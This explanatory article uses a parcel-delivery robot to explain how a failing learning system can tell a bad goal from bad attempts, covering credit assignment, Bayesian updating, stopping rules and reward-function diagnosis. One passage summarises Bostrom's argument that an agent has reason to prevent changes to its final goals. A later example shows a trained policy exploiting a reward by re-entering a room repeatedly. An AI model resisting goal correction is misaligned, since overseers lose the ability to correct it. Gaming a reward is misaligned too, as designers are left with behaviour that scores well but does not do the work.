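# When a learning system fails to reach a goal: deciding whether the goal or the attempts were at fault

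## What can be at fault when a goal is not reached?

A goal-directed system is a person, an animal or a machine that chooses its actions by what it expects them to bring about. When such a system fails, it can keep the goal and pursue it differently, or it can change the goal. Knowing only that it failed is not enough to tell which response is right. Researchers in artificial intelligence have worked on parts of this choice since about 1960, first with programs that played games and proved theorems, later with machines that learn from reward, and most recently with software agents built on language models. Psychologists have studied the same choice in people. In this field, to "blame" a part of a system for a failure is to identify it as the cause, without moral judgment, so that somebody, or the system itself, can repair the right thing.

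### One failed delivery and its possible causes

A robot carries parcels around an office building. It has a stored map, wheels, a camera and a battery, but no arm. At nine o'clock, a clerk puts a parcel in its tray and enters the goal that the parcel should be in room 12. At twenty past nine, the robot is back at its charging station with the parcel still in the tray, and the building's computer records only "undelivered". The failure could have at least six different causes.

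| Cause | What happened | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Infeasible goal | Somebody has locked room 12 for good, and it has no other entrance | Revise the goal |
| Method | The planned route led to the wrong wing | Keep the goal, plan another route |
| Execution | The route was right, but a wheel slipped on a wet floor and the robot stopped one door short | Keep the goal and the route, fix the wheel or correct for the slip |
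| Effort | The robot turned back with half the corridor still ahead of it | Do the same again for longer |
| Chance | A passer-by stood in the way until the time ran out | Change nothing, try again |
| Goal not worth having | Nobody in room 12 needs the parcel | Revise the goal, even if the robot can reach the room |

An attempt consists of method (the plan or way of acting), execution (how accurately the system carried out the plan) and effort (the time, computation or number of tries it used). Chance is part of neither the goal nor the attempt, and the system should usually learn nothing from it. A robot that permanently avoids a corridor because a passer-by once stood there gives up a good route over an event that may never recur.

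A goal is infeasible when no method available to the system can reach it in its situation, so infeasibility depends on the system. This robot has no arm, so a closed door stops it just as a locked one does, while the clerk could turn the handle. An engineer who can fit an arm may reasonably say that the robot lacked a method. But the robot had no way to get an arm at nine o'clock, so the goal was infeasible for it. A machine and its designers can therefore draw different conclusions from the same failure and both be right.

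The robot can also revise its goal to different degrees. It could lower the goal (leave the parcel outside room 12), replace it (hand the parcel to the front desk), suspend it until somebody finds a key, or drop it and return the parcel to the sender.

### Goals that are out of reach and goals that are not worth reaching

People easily confuse a goal that cannot be reached with one that should not be pursued, because both call for revision, but different evidence bears on each. If nobody can open room 12, every attempt to open it will fail, whereas some attempts would succeed if somebody could. Each failure therefore makes it somewhat more probable that the goal is infeasible, by an amount that depends on how often a sound attempt would fail even if the goal were feasible.

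Whether anybody in room 12 wants the parcel normally has no effect on the doors, wheels or passers-by that can stop the robot. The robot would fail just as often with a wanted parcel as with an unwanted one, so neither failure nor success shows whether the parcel was worth delivering. For example, a robot could bring a cancelled order to room 12 every morning without ever failing.

Faults in the goal and faults in the attempts are not always separate. Sometimes one fact causes both. If a robot is delivering a parcel to a tenant who has moved out, the door is locked and nobody needs the parcel. The failure is then evidence that the delivery isn't worth making, but only because it is a sign that the tenant has left. Attempts can also show how much time a goal requires. A delivery worth ten minutes of the robot's time may not be worth three hours, and repeated failure is one way to find out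 that it would take that long.

### Final goals and subgoals

A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake. A subgoal is one that it pursues because reaching it should help to reach another goal. Suppose a robot's final goal is to deliver a parcel to room 12. To do that it has to reach the third floor, so it sets out for the lift. If the lift is out of order, the robot can replace the subgoal "take the lift" with "take the ramp" and keep pursuing the delivery.

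*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), a philosophical paper on the motives of advanced artificial agents, gives a reason for treating final goals and subgoals differently. An agent is more likely to achieve its current final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them. This reasoning does not extend to subgoals, which an intelligent agent will change routinely as it learns more. Bostrom argues from what would serve a capable agent's goals rather than from observations of machines, and he accepts that an agent would deliberately change a final goal in some situations.

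When goals are stacked in this way, whether the goal or the attempt was at fault depends on which level one asks about. A robot that gives up on the lift has revised that subgoal, but with respect to reaching the third floor it has only changed its method. The higher goal also provides a test for the revision, so the robot should drop the lift if the ramp serves delivery better. A final goal has no higher goal to provide such a test, which is why the unwanted parcel is an awkward case. For the clerk, delivery is a subgoal of getting people what they need, so learning that nobody needs the parcel is a good reason to call it off. The robot has no reason of its own to stop, because delivery is its final goal.

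### Credit assignment

Credit assignment is the general problem of working out which parts of a system, or which of its decisions, caused a success or a failure. After a failure, this is called blame assignment. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, described the problem in his 1961 paper "Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence". Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, collected half a dozen more recent definitions and found that they all address the question he raised.

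Minsky had in mind a program that plays chess or checkers, which makes a vast number of internal decisions during a game but gets only one clear result, a win or a loss. He thought that dividing the credit equally, so that each of a million decisions gets a millionth, worked only where the decisions were nearly independent, and that machines of that kind were weak problem-solvers. His cautionary example was Friedberg's learning program, which tried to discover working programs of 64 instructions for a very simple simulated computer. Whenever a randomly generated program did its task, the learner raised the chance that each of its instructions would appear again in the same place. It learned a few extremely simple tasks, but took roughly a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky argued that instructions work in groups, so the credit should go to the group rather than to each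 instruction separately.

Allen Newell argued that the bare success or failure of a method is too little information for quick learning. He proposed breaking the task into goals and subgoals, so that one game yields many results to learn from. Minsky (2007) repeated Newell's point in *Problem Set 9*, an exercise sheet for an MIT course, and added that credit has to go to whichever levels of goals and methods were responsible. The sheet asks students to invent a rule that used to work and now fails in a slightly new situation, classify the failure, and describe a process that could detect and fix it. A weakness of Newell's scheme is that a missed goal counts against the subgoals that served it (strictly, against the rule that proposed them). If a slipping wheel made the delivery robot miss its delivery, the lift would get some of the blame even though it worked.

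Later researchers split the problem in two. *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning* (Tavakoli, 2021) defines temporal credit assignment as determining which actions in a sequence contributed to an outcome, and structural credit assignment as determining which of the components or internal decisions behind an action deserve credit for its result. For the robot, the temporal question is when the delivery went wrong, and the structural question is whether the map, the camera or the wheel controller was responsible.

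The temporal question is hard because feedback tends to arrive late and with little information about its cause, which makes it difficult to tell a lucky outcome from the result of a good choice. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate the delay with a small decision problem in which the agent chooses at every step, but only its first choice determines whether it receives a reward. The robot faces the same problem if it turns into the wrong wing in the first minute and then drives without error for the other nineteen. A learner that attributed the failure to the most recent actions would wrongly fault the driving instead of the turn.

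Sutton (1984), in *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis, explored a learning system that balanced a pole on a moving cart. The only feedback was a failure signal, which came when the pole tipped too far or the cart hit the end of its track. One part of the system chose the pushes, and another part learned from the failure signals to evaluate the situation from moment to moment. Algorithms of the second sort are now known as temporal-difference learning. In the simplest version the learner keeps an estimate V of the chance of eventual success from each situation S, and after every step moves the earlier estimate a fraction α of the way toward the later one:

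```
V(S_t)  ←  V(S_t) + α [ V(S_t+1) − V(S_t) ]
```

Suppose the robot's estimate is 0.8 at a junction and 0.3 a moment later, after it has turned left. With α at 0.1, the estimate for the junction falls from 0.8 to 0.75, long before anybody records "undelivered". The drop shows when the prospects got worse, but not whether the robot made a bad decision to turn left or made a sound decision to go straight on and turned left because a wheel slipped.

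*Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (2026) names temporal-difference learning as the standard algorithm for the temporal form of the problem and backpropagation as the standard one for the structural form. Backpropagation, the usual way of training neural networks, starts from the error at the network's output and works backwards to compute how much a small change in each connection would have altered that error. A robot told only "undelivered" has no record of what the right movement would have been, so it lacks the output error that backpropagation needs.

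### Why one failure signal cannot identify the cause

An observation helps to decide between two explanations only if it is more probable under one than under the other. The computer would record "undelivered" after any of a locked door, a wrong route, a slipped wheel, an early return or a blocked corridor, so that record does not help to decide between them. If a wet floor seemed twice as likely as a bad map before the robot set out, it should still seem twice as likely when the robot comes back with the parcel.

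The same difficulty arises inside a single component. *Reinforcement Learning*, an undated page from the University of Wisconsin, describes a network that first identifies its situation and then selects a response. After a bad overall score, the network may have identified the situation correctly and responded wrongly, or it may have misidentified the situation and selected the right response for the one it identified. A wrong response calls for changing the weights on the outputs of the parts that detect features, while a misidentification calls for retuning those parts, but either fault could produce the bad score. Similarly, the record at the charging station would be the same whether the camera read "12" as "17" or the controller drove past a "12" that the camera had read correctly.

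No part of the system is well placed to identify the cause by itself. *Learning and Memory*, a section of Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*, argues that high-level processes in the human mind have almost no information about the low-level ones, and that the processes that move the legs have none about whether the walk is toward home or toward work. Similarly, the robot's planner has no record of the slip, and its wheel controller has no record of the parcel. Telling the possible causes apart takes further observations whose results would differ depending on the cause, such as a log of wheel turns, a photograph of the door, or a second try by the clerk on foot.

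Both forms of credit assignment divide the blame among parts of the attempt, either its moments or its components. Minsky did remark in the 1961 paper that an intelligent learner should often be able to learn something definite from one experience, and he included changing a goal among his examples. But in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, researchers mostly fixed the goal in advance.

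Two terms carry the distinction there. A policy is a learned rule that maps situations to actions, or more exactly to a probability for each available action. It corresponds to the robot's way of going about deliveries, and it is what learning changes. The reward function is the formula that scores behaviour: it takes a situation and an action and returns a number. The robot's might return 1 when the parcel enters room 12 and 0 at all other times. In the standard formulation, which Pignatelli and colleagues also use, the learner looks for the policy π with the highest expected total reward:

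```
π*  ∈  argmax over π of  E[ Σ γ^t R(S_t, A_t) ]
```

Here R is the reward function, S_t and A_t are the situation and the action at time t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that usually makes later rewards count for less. The search varies the policy and keeps R fixed, so a failure can change the attempt but not the goal. If nobody can open room 12, every policy earns exactly 0, so all policies tie for best and nothing in the rewards would lead the robot to find a better route or stop trying.

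### Two opposite errors

A system that cannot identify why it failed to reach a goal must still decide whether to keep trying. It may persist with an infeasible goal or abandon a reachable one.

Persisting uses up resources, such as the robot's battery charge and time, and delays other work, such as delivering the parcels waiting in the post room. It may also make a learning system worse, because the system changes something in its attempts after each failure, and if only the goal was at fault, whatever it changes was already sound. After twenty encounters with the locked door, the robot may have discarded a correct map and recalibrated good wheels, and those changes will still be in place when it makes deliveries to room 14.

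A system that abandons a reachable goal loses both the value of the goal, such as a parcel delivery that could have succeeded, and the evidence that would have exposed the mistake. A robot that keeps returning to a locked door accumulates failures, which give anybody who counts them more and more reason to suspect the goal. But a robot that has crossed room 12 off its map makes no further attempts there, so it never has the success that would correct the map. Premature abandonment is therefore harder for the system itself to notice than persisting with an unreachable goal.

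Which error is worse depends on the stakes. If a missing parcel wastes an hour of the recipient's time, each further try takes five minutes of the robot's time, and those minutes count equally, then twelve futile tries do as much harm as one mistaken abandonment. The robot should keep trying for much longer if it is carrying medicine, while one try may be enough for an advertising catalogue.

*Learning and Memory* says that anyone solving a hard problem needs a record of what they have just done, to avoid repeating the same steps, and some way of maintaining goals, to avoid doing pointless things. A robot needs both, but they conflict. Whatever keeps the robot pursuing a goal after a wheel slips or a passer-by gets in its way also helps to keep it pursuing the goal when it meets the locked door.

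## How much does a failure say about the goal?

A single "undelivered" cannot separate a slipped wheel from a locked door, but a run of failures counts more and more against the goal. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities after new evidence, shows by how much. In words, the new probability of an explanation is proportional to its old probability times the probability it gave to what then happened. For rival causes H_1, H_2 and so on, and a failure F:

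```
P(H_i | F)  =  P(F | H_i) P(H_i)  /  Σ_j P(F | H_j) P(H_j)
```

P(H_i) is the probability of a cause before the failure (its prior), and P(F | H_i) is the probability of failing if that cause is present. The denominator only makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

### Five failures to reach room 12

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the robot allows for three possibilities before its first try. With probability 0.5, room 12 is reachable and the planned route is good, but a try succeeds only 40% of the time because people often block the corridors. With probability 0.3, the room is reachable but the route is poor, and a try succeeds 5% of the time. With probability 0.2, the goal is infeasible and no try succeeds.

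The robot then fails five times in a row. The probability of this is 0.6^5, about 0.08, if the route is good; 0.95^5, about 0.77, if the route is poor; and 1 if the goal is infeasible. Multiplying each by its prior gives 0.039, 0.232 and 0.200. Dividing these by their total gives updated probabilities of about 8% for a good route, 49% for a poor route and 42% for an infeasible goal.

The failures have nearly ruled out a good route, but they do little to show whether the route is poor or the goal is infeasible. Although the probability that the goal is infeasible has doubled, a poor route is still the most likely explanation.

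### Why a new method tests the goal better than repetition

The robot can now spend five more tries on the same route or on a new one. Suppose that, if room 12 is reachable, the new route has a 0.6 probability of being good and a 0.4 probability of being poor, and that good and poor routes have the same success rates as before. The table shows the probabilities if all five tries also fail.

| Failures so far | Reachable, first route good | Reachable, first route poor | Infeasible |
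|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Five on the first route | 8% | 49% | 42% |
| Ten on the first route | 1% | 47% | 52% |
| Five on the first route, five on a second | 5% | 28% | 67% |
| Five on the first route, one on each of five others | 3% | 20% | 77% |

If the room were reachable, five more failures on the old route would still happen 67% of the time, because that route is already suspect. Five failures on the new route would happen only 36% of the time, so they would be stronger evidence that the room is unreachable. The robot is also more likely to complete the delivery by the new route, with a 37% chance of at least one success in five tries, compared with 19% on the old one.

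Repeated failures on one route are even weaker evidence if a poor route can never succeed. A useless route and a locked room would then both produce nothing but failures, so no number of failures on the first route could raise the probability of "infeasible" above 40%. Adding failures on a second route could raise it to at most 62.5%, and adding failures on a third could raise it to at most 81%.

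These calculations assume that, if the room is reachable, whether the second route is good does not depend on whether the first one was. Two routes planned from the same faulty map would violate this assumption. In the extreme case, where the second route is good exactly when the first is, five failures on the second provide no more evidence than five further failures on the first, and the probability of "infeasible" rises no higher than 52%.

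The table also leaves out the time and money needed to devise new methods. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) includes them in an economic model of problem-solving. An agent can pay to think up approaches, each of which is either valid or flawed. If an approach is valid, work on it succeeds at a random time, which comes sooner on average when the problem is easy. Work on a flawed approach never succeeds and provides no information about difficulty. If the agent keeps working on the same few approaches without success, it becomes convinced that all of them are flawed, and its belief about the difficulty gradually returns to what it was at the start.

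When the difficulty is known, Wu's agent should give each approach a fixed amount of effort and never return to it. When the difficulty is unknown, the agent should sometimes return to an earlier approach, because failures on a second approach suggest that the problem is hard, which makes the first approach's failure weaker evidence against it. In one numerical example, the agent works on the first approach until time 1.06 and on the second until 2.12, then divides its effort between the two until 2.25 before looking for a third. There is a maximum number of approaches worth devising if hard problems are unsolvable, but if they are merely slow to solve, the agent never stops devising new ones. Wu, too, assumes that one approach's validity is independent of another's, though he says the model can accommodate some correlation.

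### A flashing monitor and a rare payoff

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length design for a benevolent artificial intelligence, Yudkowsky (2001) used the same arithmetic to explain how a machine could learn to give up without anything like pain or frustration. His imaginary machine has a camera, a microphone and control of a monitor, and its goal is to cause a loud noise. During a thunderstorm it observes that loud noises follow flashes of light. It therefore assigns 80% probability to the hypothesis that flashes cause noises and 20% to the true explanation, that both have a common cause. If flashes do cause noises, each flash should produce one 95% of the time. A noise has a value of 100 and flashing the monitor has a value of −1. After a small correction for real lightning, the expected net gain from a flash is 74.24.

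The machine flashes the monitor and no noise follows. Out of 100 possible worlds, the hypothesis is true but the flash happened to fail in 4, and the hypothesis is false in 20. The probability that the hypothesis is true therefore drops to 4 out of 24, or 17%, and the expected gain from another flash drops to 14.99, which still makes it worth trying. After a second failure, the probability falls to 1% and the expected gain to −0.06, so the machine stops.

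His second case concerns curiosity. Programmers tell the machine, with 98% confidence, that exploring produces a very valuable discovery about once in a thousand tries. After 416 failures in a row, the machine's confidence has only fallen to 97%. It reaches 90% after 1,694 failures and 1% after 8,483. Confidence falls this slowly because the hypothesis predicted 999 failures in every thousand tries, so one more failure is very weak evidence against it. By contrast, one silent flash cuts the odds on the first hypothesis by a factor of twenty, because that hypothesis predicted a noise 95% of the time.

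In both cases, the failure counts against the belief that the action leads to the goal. The noise is still worth 100 after the second silent flash, and the machine would use a loudspeaker if it found one. This fits Yudkowsky's wider argument for keeping final goals stable. Flashing was a subgoal, and it lost its value because the machine stopped believing that it would cause a noise. But the two hypotheses concern a single action, so no number of silent flashes could make the machine conclude that it cannot cause a noise at all. It would need a hypothesis about the goal, as the robot has, and some failures with other actions to reach that conclusion.

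### When another try stops being worth its cost

The usual rule is to keep trying as long as the expected gain from another try, including the value of what the system would learn from it, exceeds the resources it uses. Suppose a delivery to room 12 is worth ten times the resources used by one try. Leaving aside what it would learn, the robot should continue while the next try has more than a 10% chance of success. After five failures, a sixth try on the old route has a 6% chance and a first try on a new route has a 15% chance, so the robot should abandon the old route but keep trying to reach room 12.

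If the new route then fails twice, its chance of success on the next try falls to 8%. A third route would still have an 11% chance, but a robot without one should abandon the delivery, even though there is a 44% chance that room 12 is reachable. The robot should give up when none of its ways of trying is worth the effort, even if it doesn't believe that the goal is infeasible or very probably so.

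Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, apply such a rule to software agents that lack a piece of information. A purchasing agent, for example, needs to know the longest acceptable delivery time. It can search earlier orders, where the answer may or may not be, or it can ask a busy manager. Let p be the probability that the answer is in the records and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

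```
q(k)  =  p α (1 − α)^k  /  [ 1 − p + p (1 − α)^k ]
```

With p at 0.6 and α at 0.5, the chance that the next search succeeds is 30% at first, 4.3% after four failures and 2.2% after five. In the example, the agent has already sent the manager a question and is waiting for a reply. If the agent finds the answer itself, it saves 3 units of cost on average, and each search adds 0.1. A search is therefore worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 3.3%, so the agent stops after five failures.

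The stopping point also depends on how bad the alternative is. In the same example, an agent that has not yet sent its question asks the manager at once if the penalty for interrupting is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

A rule that counts only the direct gain from the next try can stop too early. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) makes this point about language-model agents that can either continue a task or pass it up to a higher level. It computes the value of continuing by working backwards from the last possible step:

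```
V_t(b)  =  min { cost of escalating,  κ + E[ V_t+1(B_t+1) | B_t = b ] }
```

Here V_t(b) is the lowest expected remaining cost at step t, given the agent's present belief b, and κ is the cost of one more step. B_t+1 is the belief the agent will hold after that step, which it cannot know yet. On average, the later belief equals the present one. For instance, before the robot tries the second route five times, the probability of "infeasible" is 42%. There is a 63% chance that this probability will rise to 67%, and a 37% chance that the robot will deliver the parcel and the probability will fall to zero, so the average is still 42%. The extra evidence is useful because the robot can act differently in the two cases.

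Yudkowsky conjectured, without proving it, that a system could decide correctly by looking only one try ahead. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, an undated chapter from the UCLA mathematics department, supports him in some cases. It shows that looking one step ahead is optimal for problems where, once the one-step calculation favours stopping, it will favour stopping at every later stage too. Making one noise by flashing one monitor is such a problem, since each failure only lowers the chance of success.

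If the machine's goal is to produce two noises, the conjecture fails. A success on the third flash would prove that flashes work and make a fourth worth about 93. The third flash has slightly less than a 1% chance of succeeding, so the possibility of a worthwhile fourth adds about 0.9 to the third's value. This turns Yudkowsky's loss of 0.06 into a gain of about 0.8, so the machine should flash again.

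### Where the calculation goes wrong

The answers are reliable only if the starting probabilities are. If the robot had put "infeasible" at 1% instead of 20%, the same five failures would have raised it to 3% instead of 42%. If it had started at zero, no number of failures would have raised it. Wang and colleagues exclude the case in which the agent is certain that the answer is in the records, because such an agent might never find a reason to stop searching. They also assume that the agent knows p and α or has estimates of them, and leave the harder case, in which it doesn't, to later work.

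Philosophers of science know the difficulty as the Duhem–Quine problem. A failed prediction shows that something is wrong with a theory or with the auxiliary assumptions behind the test, but not which. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, a review of why people's beliefs survive contrary evidence, uses a formula for dividing the blame. Let h be the central belief and a the auxiliary one, and suppose the evidence d shows only that they cannot both be true:

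```
P(h | d)  =  P(h) · [ 1 − P(a | h) ]  /  [ 1 − P(a | h) P(h) ]
```

Suppose h is "room 12 is reachable", a is "the route is good", and a has probability 0.5 if h is true. After a failed attempt, someone who began 90% sure of h ends up 82% sure, and someone who began 50% sure ends up 33% sure. A strong prior belief that the goal is reachable shifts the blame to the method. Gershman argues that this is sound inference and need not be wishful thinking.

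Keeping a theory and blaming something else for its failures can still lead to error. When the astronomer Le Verrier studied irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, he kept Newton's theory and blamed an unseen planet, which turned out to be Neptune. He explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit the same way, and he believed until his death in a planet, Vulcan, that does not exist.

Gershman took the formula from the philosopher Michael Strevens, whose *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) argues that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against those who think the blame cannot be divided, and offers an alternative. Neither solution supplies the priors, and there may be little to base them on when nobody has tried the goal before.

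Leaving a cause off the list does similar damage, because its share of the probability goes to the listed causes. Suppose there was also a 10% chance of a hidden fault in the robot that makes every attempt fail on every route. With the other priors scaled down to make room, five failures would put "infeasible" at 34% instead of 42%. Trying new routes would never distinguish the fault from the locked room, since every attempt fails in both cases. However many attempts failed, "infeasible" could never rise above 64%, whereas a robot that left the fault off its list would approach certainty that the goal was infeasible.

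Attempts that share a weakness are the third source of error, and they greatly delayed the search for Air France flight 447. The aircraft crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 with two flight recorders, each fitted with a beacon that should have sounded under water. Two ships listened for 31 days and heard nothing. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how they later mapped where the wreck probably lay. They gave each beacon a 0.8 chance of having survived the crash, and the ships a 0.9 chance of hearing a working beacon within range. Ships passing close to the wreck therefore had a 92% chance of hearing at least one beacon if the beacons survived or failed independently, and a 72% chance if they survived or failed together. The team settled on 77%, so after the ships heard nothing, they cut the weight of every spot the ships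 had passed to 23% of its former value.

The wreck was in the area where the ships had listened. A recovered beacon gave no signal even with a charged battery, and Stone and colleagues think that both beacons had failed. If so, the ships spent a month repeating a method that could not have worked. The next search used sonar, which needs no beacon, but in an area where the ships had not listened. Because the searchers changed both the method and the place, they never tested whether the ships had heard nothing because the method had failed.

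Stone and colleagues doubted the beacons enough to draw a second map that ignored the lack of a signal. Searchers found the wreck in 2011, after a week, in one of that map's high-probability areas. The team later judged that it should have calculated the probabilities of beacon failure and wreck location together. As *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) explains, a joint calculation would have covered both dead beacons and working ones that the ships had missed. Using the team's figures for beacons that fail together, if ships near the wreck heard nothing, the probability that the beacons were dead would have been 71%.

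They were more cautious about another failure, the aircraft search that took almost six days to find any floating debris. They allowed a 0.7 probability that this search had been ineffective for reasons unknown to them. The figure was a guess, but including one like it is a practical way to allow for causes that nobody has listed.

Successes can mislead as well. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) applies Bayes' rule to a language model that writes a program and tries again whenever a set of tests rejects it. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, gets 87% of its tries right on easy short programming problems and 13% on hard ones, and the tests catch only three in four wrong programs. One rejection therefore raises the probability that the task is hard from 42% to about 83%. But about 63% of the programs that pass the tests on a hard task would be wrong, compared with 4% on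 an easy one. An agent that keeps trying until something passes may therefore treat an infeasible task as solved.

### Evidence of infeasibility and proof of it

In the room 12 example, failures alone never bring the probability of "infeasible" to 100%, since even a good route can fail many times by bad luck. To reach 99%, the robot would need 98 failures on the first route, or 30 spread equally over six independent routes. A failure proves that a goal is infeasible only if the attempt would certainly have succeeded on a feasible one. In Wang and colleagues' model, for example, if a search is sure to find any answer that is in the records, one empty search shows that the answer isn't there.

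Proving that a goal is infeasible does not require any attempts. The proof starts from a description of the situation and shows that no sequence of available actions leads to the goal. Some planning programs can produce such proofs. If the robot's map is complete and every way into room 12 leads through a door that the robot cannot open, we can tell that the goal is infeasible before the robot moves.

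However, the proof depends on the map, which may be wrong. If there is a 5% chance that the map leaves out an entrance to room 12, the robot should allow up to a 5% chance that the room is reachable, even if the proof is valid. Failed deliveries will add little evidence, because they are already expected from the map. A parcel arriving in room 12 would show that the map was wrong.

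## How can the cause of a failure be located?

A robot that only counts its failures may associate them with a particular route or room, but it cannot trace them to a worn wheel or an error in its program. To find the faulty part, somebody has to examine what happened during the attempt or compare it with one that went better. A program can check each step of its reasoning against a description of how it should proceed, and the designers of a learning system can compare the scores of good and bad behaviour. More recently, researchers have had language models read the logs of failed runs and let software agents rewrite their own code after a failure.

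### A program that checks its own reasoning

*Plan Debugging in an Intentional System*, by Collins, Birnbaum and colleagues, described an agent that uses a model of itself to work out whether a failure came from its planning or its execution. *A Model-Based Approach to Blame Assignment*, by Stroulia and Goel (1996), looked for faults in the reasoning steps. Their program, Autognostic, runs on top of another program, monitors it and repairs it after a failure. They tested it most thoroughly on a route planner called Router.

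Autognostic needs its designers to write a model of the program it monitors. The model describes tasks, methods and knowledge. A task has an input, an output and a statement of how a correct output relates to the input, such as that a path has to begin at the starting point. A method is one way of doing a task by breaking it into smaller tasks. Router has two methods for finding a path, one using a map and the other using its memory of problems it has already solved. The smaller tasks can have methods of their own, and so on down to tasks that a single piece of code carries out.

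While Router runs, Autognostic records the methods used and the output of each subtask, and checks every output against the model. When an output contradicts the model, the search for the cause begins at the first task where this happened. If every check passes but a user supplies a better path than Router's, the search begins with the whole task and works down through the subtasks that helped produce the bad answer.

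Stroulia and Goel describe such a search in *Evaluating a PSM specification language in Adaptive Design*. The robot Reflecs had to collect boxes in an office. In a simulation, it drove up to a box and then rocked back and forth beside it. According to the model, every step should have produced a movement well above zero until the robot reached the box. The movement shrank to nothing near the box, so Autognostic stopped the robot and traced the movement to its source. One subtask combined two pushes, one toward the goal and one away from any stationary object. The box was both the goal and a stationary object, so the pushes were equal and opposite, and the subtask could not combine them.

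Autognostic could either replace the combining step with one that copes with opposite pushes, perhaps by moving the robot at random, or change one of the pushes. It replaced the routine that pushed the robot away from objects, because the model already included another avoidance routine that steered clear only of known obstacles. With that routine, Reflecs reached the box. Autognostic did not invent this solution, since the engineers had developed the routine to deal with this problem.

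After a repair, Autognostic runs the failed task again, and if the task still fails, it looks for another cause. A success shows that the repair was sufficient, but not that the repaired part was the only possible cause, since a random movement might also have freed Reflecs. The original avoidance routine still works well when the robot has nothing to pick up, and is more efficient than the new one in that case. Stroulia and Goel therefore had Autognostic keep both versions, with the old one as the default and the new one for similar failures.

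Autognostic can trace a failure to a reasoning step that is specified too loosely or too strictly, to the way the steps are organised, or to missing or wrong knowledge. Stroulia and Goel add more detailed cases in *Learning Problem-Solving Concepts by Reflecting on Problem Solving*. If the user's better path has properties that Router's other method would have produced, the rules for choosing between methods need to change. If a task's output contradicts the model but the final answer is acceptable, the model's description of the task is wrong, and the task itself can stay as it is.

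All of these faults belong to the attempt or to the description of it. Finding a path is the highest-level task in the model, so no check could show that the path wasn't worth finding. If the model is precise enough, though, Autognostic can work out whether the program could have produced the desired answer, and can redesign the program if it couldn't. This would be like the delivery robot fitting itself with an arm to open the door, instead of needing an engineer to do it.

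In the main test, Stroulia and Goel gave Router 150 random problems, trained it with Autognostic on 40 of them, and then ran the modified Router on all 150 again. They did this twice for each of three random selections of 40, once with the shortest path as feedback and once with the path that took the fewest search steps. All six experiments showed a statistically significant improvement. However, the test problems included the training problems, and Autognostic changed Router's knowledge far more often than its procedure. Some of the gain may therefore have come from storing corrected answers, which requires much less diagnosis than the Reflecs case did. Stroulia and Goel also tried Autognostic on Kritik2, a program that designs devices, but only on single problems they had picked to cover a variety of faults.

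The method can find a fault only if its model is detailed enough. If the statements about correct outputs are vague, a bad output passes the checks. If the model treats a large piece of the program as one task, Autognostic can identify the piece as faulty but can't locate the fault inside it. Detailed monitoring is also slow. It took 3.44 seconds per step on Reflecs, compared with 0.08 seconds when Autognostic only followed the robot's progress from outside. In that faster arrangement, the detailed checks began only after the robot had started to repeat itself.

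Stroulia and Goel concede that the approach does not suit systems made of many small, closely interacting elements. Neural networks are such systems, and a policy produced by reinforcement learning is usually a neural network. To diagnose such a policy, designers need a test that works without a description of the network's parts.

### Is the training at fault, or the reward function?

Ng gives such a test in *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, a lecture for a Stanford course. His example is a helicopter controller that learned to fly in a simulator but flies much worse than a human pilot. The designers could improve the simulator, the learning algorithm or the formula that scores the flying, and need to know which to work on.

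Ng first asks whether the controller flies well in the simulator. If it does, and flies badly only in reality, the simulator is at fault. If it flies badly in both, the designers score the human pilot's flying with the same formula and compare the result with the controller's. Ng's formula is a cost, the squared distance between the helicopter's position and the desired one, so lower is better. For a reward function, where higher is better, the rule becomes:

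```
J(good behaviour)  >  J(trained policy)   →   training fell short
J(good behaviour)  ≤  J(trained policy)   →   the reward function is wrong
```

J is the average total reward that a way of behaving earns. Suppose the delivery robot earns 10 points each time the parcel enters room 12 and loses 1 point for every minute it drives. A clerk steers it by remote control and delivers the parcel in 6 minutes, which scores 4. The trained policy drives around for 20 minutes without finding the room and scores −20. The reward function ranks the two runs correctly, but training failed to find the better one.

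Now suppose that room 12 is farther away, so the clerk needs 12 minutes and scores −2. The trained policy never leaves the charging station and scores 0. The learning algorithm has worked correctly, because staying put scores higher than delivering. More training would not help. The designers have to change the formula, for example by awarding 20 points for a delivery, which would raise the clerk's score to 8.

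The first result does not rule out a fault in the reward function, because it compares only two behaviors. Suppose the designers of the robot with the nearby room improve the learning algorithm and train again. With the new policy, the robot reaches the room in 6 minutes, then drives out and back in every 2 minutes with the parcel still in its tray, until 20 minutes are up.

| Situation | Clerk's run | Trained policy | Fault found |
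|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby room, first training | 10 − 6 = 4 | 0 − 20 = −20 | Training |
| Distant room | 10 − 12 = −2 | 0 | Reward function |
| Nearby room, better training | 10 − 6 = 4 | 8 × 10 − 20 = 60 | Reward function |

The formula had always rewarded repeated entries, but the first policy was too poor to exploit this. Designers should therefore repeat the comparison whenever training improves. The first result also doesn't show what was wrong with the training. The robot may have practised too little, the algorithm may be weak, or the network may be too small to represent a good policy.

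The good behaviour can also come from another system, as when Ng applies the same test to two spam filters. The first misclassifies 2% of spam and 2% of legitimate mail. The second misclassifies 10% of spam but only 0.01% of legitimate mail. The designers prefer the second filter's results but want to use the first because it needs less computation. They score both filters with the formula that the first was trained to maximise. If the second scores higher, training failed to maximise the formula. Otherwise, the formula doesn't measure what the designers care about.

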